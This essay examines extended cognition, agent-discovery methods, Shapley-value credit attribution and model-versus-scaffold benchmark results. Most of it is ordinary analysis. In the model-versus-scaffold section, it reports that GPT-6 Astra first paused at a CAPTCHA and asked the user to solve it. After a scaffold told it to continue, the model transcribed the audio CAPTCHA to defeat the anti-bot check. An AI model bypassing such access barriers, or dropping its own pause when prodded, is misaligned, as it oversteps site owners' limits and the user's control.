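In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) used a computer mouse to try to detect a shift in the boundary of a cognitive system. The philosopher Martin Heidegger had observed that someone hammering smoothly attends to the job and not the hammer, until something goes wrong with the hammer. Dotov, Nie and Chemero took this to suggest that a tool is part of the user's cognitive system while it works smoothly and drops out when it malfunctions.

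Six students played a game in which they used a mouse to herd a dot that fled from the pointer, trying to keep it near the middle of the screen. Each student played six one-minute trials while counting backwards aloud by threes. About halfway through each trial, the pointer jumped about at random near its correct position for three seconds. A motion tracker followed a marker on the student's ring finger.

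The researchers wanted to know whether the small irregularities in the hand's acceleration were related to one another over long stretches of time. Their method, *detrended fluctuation analysis*, adds up the acceleration readings into a running total and cuts the total into blocks of n readings. It subtracts the straight-line trend from each block and finds the typical size of what is left, F(n). They then repeated this with longer blocks and looked for a relation of the form

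F(n) ∝ n^α

If the irregularities are independent of one another (white noise), α is 0.5, so blocks four times as long have fluctuations twice as large. If α is 1, the fluctuations are four times as large. This second pattern is called *pink noise* or 1/f noise, in which each movement is still related to movements long before it.

Before the disturbance, α was clearly above 0.5. While the mouse malfunctioned, α fell significantly towards 0.5 but stayed just above it. Afterwards, it returned to a level that did not differ from the initial one.

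Dotov and colleagues argued that pink noise is a sign of an *interaction-dominant* system, in which the parts continually change one another's behaviour at many time scales at once. In a *component-dominant* system, by contrast, separate parts with fixed jobs pass results to each other. The researchers found pink noise where the hand meets the mouse, so they concluded that hand and mouse belonged to one interaction-dominant system, which the disturbance partly broke up. In a second experiment, nine students counted more slowly while the mouse was malfunctioning, which fits the idea that the mouse had become something they had to attend to.

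The fall in α could simply reflect the random number generator that produced the pointer's jumps. A player who corrects for random jumps will make partly random movements, so the hand's movements should then look more like white noise whether or not the mouse had ever been part of the player's cognitive system. Players may also have counted more slowly because the game had become harder.

Inferring interaction dominance from pink noise is also problematic, because component-dominant systems can produce pink noise too, as Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011) conceded in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*. They reanalysed the same recordings with a stricter measure, *multifractal* analysis. Using a single exponent assumes that small and large fluctuations follow the same scaling rule. Multifractal analysis calculates a separate exponent for each size of fluctuation and measures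 how widely the exponents spread. A wide spread is harder to explain by separate components.

The average spread was 0.236 before the disturbance, 0.202 in the stretch that included it and 0.199 afterwards, a narrowly significant difference statistically. The spread did not recover after the mouse returned to normal. If the spread measures whether the mouse is part of the system, the mouse stayed outside the system for the rest of the trial, whereas the earlier measure showed it coming back in. Nie and colleagues suggest that the disturbance was tiring. They checked for fatigue by comparing the six trials with one another, which would not reveal a decline within each minute. Every recorded trial contained a disturbance, so there was no undisturbed minute to compare, and a simple decline over the minute would produce much the same three averages.

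### Later experiments, and what coupling can't show

The finding has held up reasonably well as a finding about movement. In *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017) used a stronger disturbance in a similar game. Multifractal measures again suggested that the tool had become less integrated. Players also controlled the game less well and remembered more of its irrelevant features, as one might expect if their attention had shifted from the task to the tool.

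In *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022) had 74 students play a herding game without any disturbance. Thirty-eight used a mouse, and 36 moved the pointer with a bare hand tracked by cameras. The researchers compared each recording with 40 scrambled versions that kept its simple correlations but removed any interactions across time scales. The real recordings differed from the scrambled ones in 187 of 190 cases with the mouse and 174 of 180 with the hand. The spread was wider with the mouse, which the researchers tentatively attributed to a richer set of interactions in the extended system. However, the accelerometer was inside the mouse in one group and on the back of a glove in the other, and a mouse sliding on a table may simply move differently from a hand.

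The bare-hand result matters more here because, if the pattern appears both with and without a mouse, its presence isn't enough to show that the mouse is part of the system.

Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, asked blindfolded people standing in front of a doorway to judge whether they could walk through it. Participants explored the opening with either a wooden rod or an Enactive Torch, a handheld device that vibrates more strongly on the wrist when a surface is near. The researchers could analyse data from 19 of the 27 participants. The scaling exponents averaged 1.29 with the rod and 1.27 with the torch, between pink noise at 1 and a random walk at 1.5. The researchers count this as support for treating person and tool as one system, because healthy hearts and brains also show *self-similar* patterns, which look alike at different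 scales. They acknowledge that one such pattern would not be enough on its own. Self-similar shapes also occur in things that do not think, including coastlines and broccoli, which the paper mentions as natural examples.

Favela and colleagues themselves distinguish a tool that affects a cognitive process from one that is part of it. Adams and Aizawa object that showing the first doesn't establish the second, and better measurements of the coupling don't answer that objection. Two wrestlers are coupled as tightly as any hand and mouse. Each changes what the other does from one fraction of a second to the next, and they make up a system if we want to explain the bout. But a plan to trip the other man belongs to one wrestler, and we can't find out which one by measuring how strongly the two are coupled.

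Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), in *The Over-Extended Mind?*, define an interaction-dominant system as one in which it is impossible to distinguish separate causal components. This definition fits the mouse experiment awkwardly, because the researchers broke up the system by altering a link they had identified beforehand, the one from mouse to pointer. They could measure a change in the coupling across that link, but they had already chosen the mouse as the part that might be inside or outside the system.

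### Markov blankets

A different approach uses statistics. The *Markov blanket* of a variable is a set of other variables such that, once you know their values, the remaining variables provide no further information about that variable.

A heating system gives a four-variable example. Let E be whether the room is cold, S whether the thermometer reads cold, I whether the controller is calling for heat, and A whether the heater is running. The room is cold half the time, and each later variable matches the one before it with probability 0.9:

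E → S → I → A

If we know only that the room is cold, the probability that the controller is calling for heat is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the room is warm, it is 0.18, so the room's temperature is strong evidence of what the controller is doing. But if we also know that the thermometer reads cold and the heater is running, the probability is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99 whether the room is cold or warm. This independence from the room makes the thermometer and the heater the controller's Markov blanket.

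The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use Markov blankets to mark the edge of living things and of agents. They argue that anything that lasts must stay distinct from its surroundings. The world can affect what is inside only through *sensory* states, like a thermometer, and the inside can affect the world only through *active* states, like a heater. A cell membrane seems to fit this description well. The definition is attractive for the attribution problem because it could apply to a cell, a sailor or a whole crew, without assuming that the boundary is the skin.

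Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that this confuses two uses of Markov blankets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced them as a tool for reasoning with a model, where they show which variables the modeller can ignore. Treating a blanket as an agent's physical boundary is a much stronger claim, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that it needs further philosophical assumptions, which the mathematics doesn't supply.

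The heating system example supports them. The thermometer also has a Markov blanket, consisting of the room and the controller. Every other variable in the model has one too, and nobody thinks they are all agents. Worse, the controller's boundary changes if the modeller leaves out the thermometer. Its blanket then consists of the room and the heater. The room was outside the boundary and is now part of it, even though the physical system hasn't changed.

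Friston's supporters could reasonably reply that the model should include the thermometer because the building has one. But the modeller then needs to know how the building works before they can use the Markov blanket to find where its parts end.

### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for agents by experiment. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water well, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is one, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

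Their simplest example has a mouse, this time an animal, in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D). Because of some ice, it reaches the chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side, which settles its position (X). The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't (U). Its chances are:

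- Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that has learned this goes right. To discover from outside that it is an agent, the investigator first gives each of the three variables a *mechanism*, which describes how that variable is set. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness p and the cheese placement q.

The investigator then tests each pair of the six variables by changing one and seeing whether the other responds, with the remaining four held fixed. There are 30 such tests, counting both directions, and each may need several settings. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, so the mouse's rule switches to "go left". Changing p instead, from 0.75 to 0.25, has the same effect, because a mouse that usually slips the wrong way does better by aiming away from the cheese.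 The decision rule therefore depends on both the cheese and the ice.

Next the investigator finds out what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse's decision rule then no longer responds to changes in the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the investigator can't run the same test on it, and the cheese counts as a goal.

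The last check is whether the mouse adjusts its choice because of what the choice causes. The investigator puts the mouse on a random side regardless of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to respond even to the placement of the cheese, and its rule stops changing with q. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U the goal it serves. It assigns decisions and goals connected in this way to the same agent.

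This requires that the mouse can find out about the changes, so the experimenter has to keep each new arrangement in place over many trials, until the mouse has finished learning. If the experimenter moved the cheese for a single trial, without warning, the mouse would go right as usual and look no more adaptable than the rock.

### What the procedure misses

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent chooses whatever gives it the best expected result. The procedure could miss a mouse that goes right out of habit and would change only if it went hungry for a week. The investigator must also include the cheese, or something on the way to it, among the variables, and be able to make changes that give the mouse a reason to act differently.

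A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would work that way, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The finished policy is frozen and generally would not adapt to a different world, but the training process would have produced a different policy there.

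Whether a frozen policy counts as an agent depends on which inputs the investigator includes in the diagram. Suppose an AI with a frozen policy reads a notice that the "delete" button now archives files, and starts using the button more freely. If the diagram includes the notice as an input to the AI's decision, the input has changed but the decision rule has not. If the diagram leaves out the notice, the rule appears to have changed, and the frozen policy looks like an agent.

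The choice of variables matters just as much to the question of whether a team can be an agent. Suppose all ten sailors on the *Palau* adjust their work to make the fix accurate. If an investigator records accuracy as a single shared goal, ten decisions will be connected to one goal, and the procedure will yield one agent. If the investigator instead records how much each sailor cares about the result as ten separate goals, it will yield ten. Kenton and colleagues in effect rule out the case where several agents share a goal by assuming that different agents' decisions and goals form separate clusters. This simplification is reasonable for their purposes but does not settle the dispute about teams.

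Finding an agent also doesn't locate the ability that prompted the search. Clever Hans would probably pass the test for agency, since a horse can learn to tap differently if different taps earn the carrots. Passing would establish that he wanted carrots, but he couldn't add. The alidade would fail the test, even though it is as good a component of the position fix as anything else on the ship.

### What each method has to be given

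None of these methods starts from nothing.

| Method | Variables | Time scale | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of information flow | The things that may exchange information, and a measure of the exchange | The investigator chooses it, and it decides which links count as strong | None |
| Correlations in hand movement | One record of movement, and a suspected part such as the mouse | The length of recording to analyse, which was 5 seconds in the first mouse study and 15 in the reanalysis | A disturbance of the suspected part, though some studies use none |
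| Markov blanket | Every variable in the model, with their joint probabilities | Whatever period the model describes | None |
| Causal discovery of agents | Possible decisions, their consequences, and how each is set | Long enough for any learning to finish | The ability to set every variable and every mechanism |

Methods that need no interventions are the easiest to apply, but also the most likely to mislead. For example, thermometers in two neighbouring houses will rise and fall together because of the weather. An investigator who estimates information flow from such correlations alone may conclude that the houses are communicating. Warming one house and watching the thermometer in the other would reveal the mistake.

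Causal discovery includes that safeguard, but few investigators can run the experiments it requires. Nobody could have repeatedly returned the *Palau* to the same spot in San Diego harbour, each time changing one thing about how the ship responded to its crew and waiting for the sailors to adapt. Kenton and colleagues think their procedure is most likely to be automated where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

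## Can credit for a behaviour be divided among the parts?

The experiments on the *Palau*'s alidade and log test whether each one is a component of the position fix. Even a complete list of components wouldn't show how much of the fix each supplied, and people often want to know that too. For example, if a company replaces both the model and the scaffold of its AI agent and the agent does better, it will want to know how much of the improvement came from each.

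### Bricks, mortar and fields

Credit is sometimes easy to divide. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But suppose one man only prepares the mortar and his partner does all the laying. Comparing the amount of mortar in the wall with the amount of brick would then be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, and he thought it even more absurd to attribute a certain number of inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

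The 1988 paper *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010) gives a case from physics where credit can be divided. Gravity and electricity both act on a particle. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical one, so we can work out each force without knowing the other one. If both pull the same way and gravity pulls three times as hard, three quarters of the acceleration is due to gravity.

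Credit can be divided among causes when their effects add up. A man who lays a hundred bricks adds a hundred bricks to the wall, whatever his colleague does. Dividing credit stops making sense when causes interact, so that the effect of one depends on the state of the other.

In a 1958 textbook, the psychologist Donald Hebb compared asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence with asking how much a field's width contributes to its area (quoted in Tredoux, 2019, *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles*). A field 300 metres wide and 400 metres long covers 120,000 square metres, none of which can be credited to the width alone. Making the field a metre wider adds 400 square metres, but would add 800 if the field were twice as long.

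Tredoux objects that logarithms turn the product into a sum, log(width × length) = log(width) + log(length), so we can compare the width and length like other quantities that add. The algebra is right, but the shares depend on the unit of measurement. In metres, the logarithms of the width (300) and length (400) are 2.48 and 2.60, which gives the length slightly more than half of the total. In kilometres, they are −0.52 and −0.40, which gives the width 57 per cent.

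Comparing two fields removes the problem with units, because only the ratios between their sides matter. But we are then explaining the difference between two areas, not the area of one field. Differences are often easier to divide. Macmillan's textbook illustration *A geometric analogy to heritability* points out that differences in area within a group of rectangles can come entirely from their lengths. The company with the improved agent is also asking about a difference, so it might hope for an equally simple answer.

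### One agent, four scores

In an invented example, a company tests its agent on a fixed set of tasks with every combination of old and new parts, and records the percentage of tasks the agent solves with each.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 20% | 80% |

The two changes together raise the score by 70 points. If the company replaces the model first, the new model adds 10 points (from 10 to 20) and the new scaffold then adds 60. If it replaces the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 20 points and the new model then adds 50. So the new model adds either 10 or 50 points, depending on which scaffold it is used with.

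If the effects simply added up, the agent with both new parts would solve 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 per cent of the tasks. It solves 80, so the interaction effect is 40 points:

80 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 40

This could happen if the old scaffold stops every task after ten steps, so the new model can't carry out a long plan, and the old model loses track of the task after ten steps however many the scaffold allows. Taking logarithms doesn't remove the interaction here either. The new model alone doubles the score and the new scaffold alone triples it, so together they would score 60 per cent if the effects multiplied.

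Comparing many agents doesn't settle how to divide the credit, because the result depends on which parts vary among them. Suppose a hundred companies use this agent. If they all have the new scaffold but only some have the new model, their scores are 30 or 80, and every difference comes from the model. If they all have the new model but only some have the new scaffold, their scores are 20 or 80, and every difference comes from the scaffold, even though the parts work the same way in both groups.

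The *analysis of variance* is the standard statistical method for dividing the variation in a population among its causes. Lewontin objected that its results depend on which combinations of causes are common, unless the effects simply add together. A simple change in the environment can transform even a trait that is completely heritable in one population.

### The Shapley value

A well-known rule can still divide the 70 points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing winnings among players who cooperate. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The players join one at a time, and every order is equally likely. A player's *Shapley value* is the average, over all the orders, of how much that player adds on joining.

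Let n be the number of players, and let v(C) be what a group C can achieve without the others, with v = 0 for the empty group. The value of player i is then

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum is over every group C that does not include i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The second is what i adds to C.

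In the example the players are the new model and the new scaffold, and v counts points above the original 10. There are only two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

- Model: ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = 30
- Scaffold: ½ × 20 + ½ × 60 = 40

*Why did the distribution change?*, a paper on explaining changes in data, lists the conditions that make this rule attractive. No other rule satisfies all of them, *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains:

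- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the total, here 70.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group of the others get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if we split the game into two, for instance by scoring the easy and hard tasks separately, each player's shares in the two games add up to the player's share in the whole.

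### What does a share of 30 points mean?

The model's 30 points are its separate effect of 10 plus half of the 40-point interaction. The scaffold's 40 points are its separate effect of 20 plus the other half. The equal split comes from the symmetry condition, not from any test of the agent. The interaction needs both parts, so there is no reason to credit one more than the other for it.

The new model adds 10 points to an agent with the old scaffold and 50 to one with the new scaffold. A customer who read that the model was "worth 30 points" and installed it with the old scaffold would gain 20 points less than expected.

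Suppose the four scores had been 10, 40, 50 and 80 instead. The new model now adds 30 points with either scaffold, and the new scaffold adds 40 with either model, so there is no interaction. The Shapley values are still 30 and 40, even though the parts of this agent work independently and those of the earlier agent do little without each other. The averaging removes this difference, and anyone who wants to know where the ability to solve the tasks resides needs that information.

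A company that replaced its scaffold in March and its model in June can truthfully report that the score rose by 20 points and then by 50. But those figures don't measure the quality of the parts, because they would have been 10 and 60 if the company had made the same changes in the opposite order.

### Changing the starting point or the list of parts

The shares also depend on what the analyst compares the agent with. The example started from an old model and an old scaffold. Suppose the analyst starts from nothing at all. The new scaffold with no model solves no tasks, and the new model with no scaffold solves, say, 5 per cent. The complete agent still solves 80. The shares are now

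- Model: ½ × 5 + ½ × 80 = 42.5
- Scaffold: ½ × 0 + ½ × 75 = 37.5

The scaffold gets more of the credit for the gain over last year's agent, but the model gets more of the credit for the gain over having no agent. Both calculations are correct, and the agent is the same in both.

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of baseline matters in practice. They ranked models in four roles within an agent, then changed the baseline model and ranked them again. For reasoning, 92 per cent of the pairwise rankings stayed the same. For reflection, in which the agent reviews its own failures, only 58 per cent did, and about half would stay the same by chance.

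The analyst also chooses how to list the parts, and this choice can change the shares. An analyst might count the scaffold as two players, its tools and its memory. The three parts can then be added in six orders. Suppose the scaffold has an effect only when both its tools and its memory are new. The model adds 50 points in the two orders where it comes last and 10 in the other four, so its share is (2 × 50 + 4 × 10) ÷ 6 ≈ 23.3. Suppose instead that either the new tools or the new memory is enough to give the scaffold's whole effect. The model then adds 10 points in the two orders where it comes first and 50 in the other four, so its share is about 36.7.

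| How the analyst counts the scaffold | Model's share | Scaffold's total share |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 30 | 40 |
| Two parts, both needed | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Two parts, either one enough | 36.7 | 33.3 |

In all three rows, the agent has the same four scores of 10, 20, 30 and 80. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues prove a similar result for the inputs of a trained model. If one input is an exact copy of another, counting it separately can change the shares of all the inputs, even though the predictions stay the same. They imagine two audits of one model that reach different figures for the influence of a sensitive characteristic, because only one audit lists a second input that always matches that characteristic.

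### Taking out one part at a time

Engineers more often use a less demanding method called ablation, in which they remove one part from the finished agent and measure the loss. In the example, going back to the old model lowers the score by 50 points and going back to the old scaffold lowers it by 60. These losses add up to 110 points, though the whole improvement was only 70, because each loss includes the full 40-point interaction. For the same reason, the losses from removing Clever Hans and from removing his questioner's knowledge added up to more than the original score. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, introduces Shapley's rule to students with the extreme case, in which nothing works unless every member is present, so removing any one member loses everything.

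Ablation has the opposite problem when parts can replace each other. In the version of the agent where either the new tools or the new memory is enough, the agent still solves 80 per cent of the tasks when only one of them is removed. An engineer who concluded that both were useless and removed both would see the score fall to 20 per cent.

Shapley has an example with the same structure. One player owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and only a complete pair can be sold, for a dollar. Taking away either right glove costs the group nothing, so ablation credits the whole dollar to the left glove. Shapley's rule gives two-thirds of a dollar to the left glove's owner and a sixth to each of the others. Their shares reflect the need for a right glove, which ablation misses, but a share of a sixth doesn't show that the two right gloves are interchangeable.

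One remedy is to look for sets of parts instead of giving each part a number. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) considers a computing service that fails only if both of its components fail. When both are healthy, the health of either one fully explains why the service is running. The paper's method therefore gives each component the maximum score of 1, and gives the pair 1 as well. It then reports the smallest sets that explain the outcome. For the agent, this method would list "new model and new tools" and "new model and new memory" as two sufficient ways of reaching 80 per cent, so an engineer could see which parts can substitute for each other.

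### Choosing what to improve

The best case for Shapley values is practical. People have to divide budgets and bonuses even when there is no natural way to divide the credit, and averaging over every order of adding the parts is less arbitrary than relying on a single chosen order. The team that built the model and the team that built the scaffold could reasonably agree in advance to split a bonus 30 to 40.

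A share can also be a literal forecast. Suppose a firm sells the new scaffold to customers who don't have it, and half of them already have the new model. The scaffold will add 60 points for customers with the new model and 20 for the rest. The average is 40, which is the scaffold's Shapley value. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) similarly describes the value as an evaluation of a player's prospects made in advance. If only a tenth of the customers have the new model, the average gain is 24, and the firm should use that figure instead.

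Shares are at best a rough guide to which part to improve next. A company with both old parts and money for one replacement should buy the new scaffold, because it adds 20 points and the new model adds 10. The table shows this directly, without any need for shares. The company might then consider building a still newer model or scaffold, but nobody has tested those parts. Shares help with that choice only if the next upgrade interacts with the rest of the agent much as the last one did.

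Shares become more useful as the number of possible combinations grows. Yang and colleagues used them to pick a model for each role in an agent. The resulting mixture scored 43.3 per cent at online shopping, against 37.5 for the best single model, but 83.8 against 86.6 at mathematics. Picking the model with the highest share for each role is therefore a sensible way to find a candidate, which the company should then test as a whole.

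For a system with two to five parts, it is better to report the outcome for every combination of parts than to report only each part's share of the credit. Lewontin argued that the real object of study is this table of outcomes for each combination of causes, which geneticists call the *norm of reaction*. Readers can calculate the shares from the table, using any starting point, but they can't reconstruct the table from the shares. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts. On one set of questions, reflection had a small positive share, yet adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212.

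Twenty parts have over a million combinations, which is too many to test them all. An investigator can instead estimate each part's share from a random sample of the orders in which the parts could be added. They can also report the scores for combinations that people are likely to use and for any pairs of parts that might substitute for each other.

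## When an AI agent succeeds, is it the model or the scaffold?

The scores in the table of old and new parts were invented. Since 2025, researchers have measured real scores by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Interpreting their results requires knowing what each part does while an agent works.

### One coding task, step by step

An online shop gives a discount on orders of ten items or more, but a customer who ordered exactly ten paid full price. A programmer asks an agent to fix the bug.

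The scaffold acts first, assembling the text the model will read. This includes the programmer's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and perhaps a page of notes from earlier work on the shop. The shop's code is too long to include, so the model has no information about it yet.

The model outputs text requesting a search of the code for the word "discount". The scaffold runs the search and sends the model the results, along with everything that came before. If the search finds 300 lines and the scaffold passes on only the first 50, the model may never receive the line that matters.

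If the model does receive the line, it reads that the discount applies when `items > 10`. It outputs the correction, `items >= 10`, in the form that the scaffold's editing tool requires. Nothing in the scaffold could have supplied this correction. The scaffold then changes the file, which the model couldn't have done itself.

The model may call the shop's tests, or the scaffold may run them after every edit. One test now fails because its author also thought that ten items should cost the full price. The scaffold returns the error message, and the model has to work out that the test is wrong and the new code is right. If the model reports success without trying again, some scaffolds stop, while others prompt it to check its work.

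When the record of a longer job exceeds the amount of text a model can read at once, the scaffold replaces the older parts with a summary. The model may write the summary, but the scaffold determines when it is written and what the model reads afterwards.

### One model, different scaffolds

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared records of the same model doing the same task in different scaffolds. In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In both runs they compared, it started an image editor with a script that lacked the command to quit, so the editor waited forever.

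A scaffold called PI set no time limit on commands, and the run stayed blocked until the 40-minute deadline. Another, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout to the model, Kimi. Kimi then identified the missing command, found that the editor had already saved the new image, checked it and finished. The run took 11 minutes.

The model diagnosed the problem after the scaffold signalled that something was wrong. Kimi never had the chance to recover from such a mistake in PI, so its failure there isn't evidence that it can't. The success was also partly luck, because the stuck command had saved the image before it got stuck. In ten other pairs of runs, Li and colleagues found that the model itself started the response to 180 of the 192 signs of failure they examined.

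Even an uninformative message from the scaffold can change the outcome. In another task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated programs. In three different scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message telling the model to continue with the original task, and later sent it again. The model then installed a speech recognizer, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed it and completed the task.

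The message contained nothing about CAPTCHAs, so the know-how came from the model, but whether the agent used it depended on the scaffold. An observer might conclude that GPT-6 Astra ignores such barriers after seeing only the successful run, or that it respects them after seeing only the other two.

### Does the ranking of models change?

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs. On one set of browsing tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Specialized scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on repairing software, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data.

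Changing the scaffold later reversed the ranking of two Anthropic models on CORE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's specialized scaffold, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 51. The leaderboard team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 78 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, while Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse there than in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.1 therefore led by 9 points in CORE-Agent but trailed by about 36 in Claude Code, an interaction effect of about 45 points.

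The team also found grading errors in nine tasks, and correcting them raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78 to 95 per cent. Its published score thus rose by 53 points although the model had not changed; 36 points came with the new scaffold and 17 with the new grading. Fairer grading might have raised the original 42 per cent as well. When the team planned the leaderboard, they assumed they could use the same scaffold for every model, but they now think this assumption may no longer hold.

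The leaderboard didn't run every model in every scaffold, but Li and colleagues paired each of five models with each of four scaffolds on three sets of tasks. The table gives the percentage solved on the hardest set, 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
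| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI. Li and colleagues counted only one run of each task, however, so some of this may be luck. For two scores near 50 per cent on 63 tasks, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is roughly

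√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 63 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 63) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points. Claude's 8-point lead could easily be chance. But the gap between the two models changes by 38 points from OpenHands to PI, which is about three times the standard error of that change (√2 × 9 ≈ 13). We can therefore be fairly confident that the choice of scaffold affects these two models differently, and much less confident that Claude is really the better model in OpenHands. Over all three sets of tasks, GPT-6 Astra outscored Claude in ten of the twelve comparisons within one scaffold. Both exceptions were in OpenHands.

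Other differences remain whichever scaffold is used. GPT-6 Astra beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by more than 40 points in each column of the table. But even this gap depends on the tasks. On 120 more general terminal tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro in openJiuwen earned 63 per cent of the available credit, slightly more than the 61 per cent GPT-6 Astra earned in OpenHands.

Averaging over models can hide these effects. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. The scaffolds' average scores were within 5 points of one another. Yet qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models in the scaffold with a reviewer (94 per cent) and the least compliant in the one where the model had to search for the bank's policy (82 per cent). The evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently was only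 suggestive (p = 0.07).

The evaluation organization METR found no advantage for specialized scaffolds in its tests, which estimate the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7 per cent of the samples, almost a tie. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5 per cent.

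Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench compared with CORE-Agent, but gained nothing over a very simple loop on METR's tasks. This could be because the tasks differ, or because CORE-Agent limited the model. The leaderboard team suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The team also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, in which case part of the fit between model and scaffold comes from the model's training.

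### Puzzles with and without a computer

A dispute in 2025 concerned whether researchers had tested the right system. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models failed at this and similar puzzles once the puzzles became complex enough, however much computing the models used. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models' moves deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks. It also notes that the original tests of a river-crossing puzzle included versions that were impossible to solve.

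*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the Tower of Hanoi test confused solving the puzzle with writing out the solution. In its preliminary trials, models asked to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks did so with very high accuracy.

Some arithmetic supports the objection. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.9999, and its errors are independent, its chances of a perfect solution are:

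- 8 disks: 0.9999²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.97
- 15 disks: 0.9999³²⁷⁶⁷ ≈ 0.04

The model is equally good at choosing a move in both cases, so a collapse in performance between 8 and 15 disks doesn't prove that its reasoning broke down. *LEAD* (2026) describes a better test, in which the model writes down the position after every move so that researchers can tell whether it chose a move badly or recorded it badly.

The reply also changed the system under test. A computer has to run the program to produce the moves, so the system that solves the 15-disk puzzle this way is the model with a computer. The original finding that the models couldn't reliably produce the moves by themselves still holds. A model may have learned the Hanoi program in training, since it appears in many textbooks.

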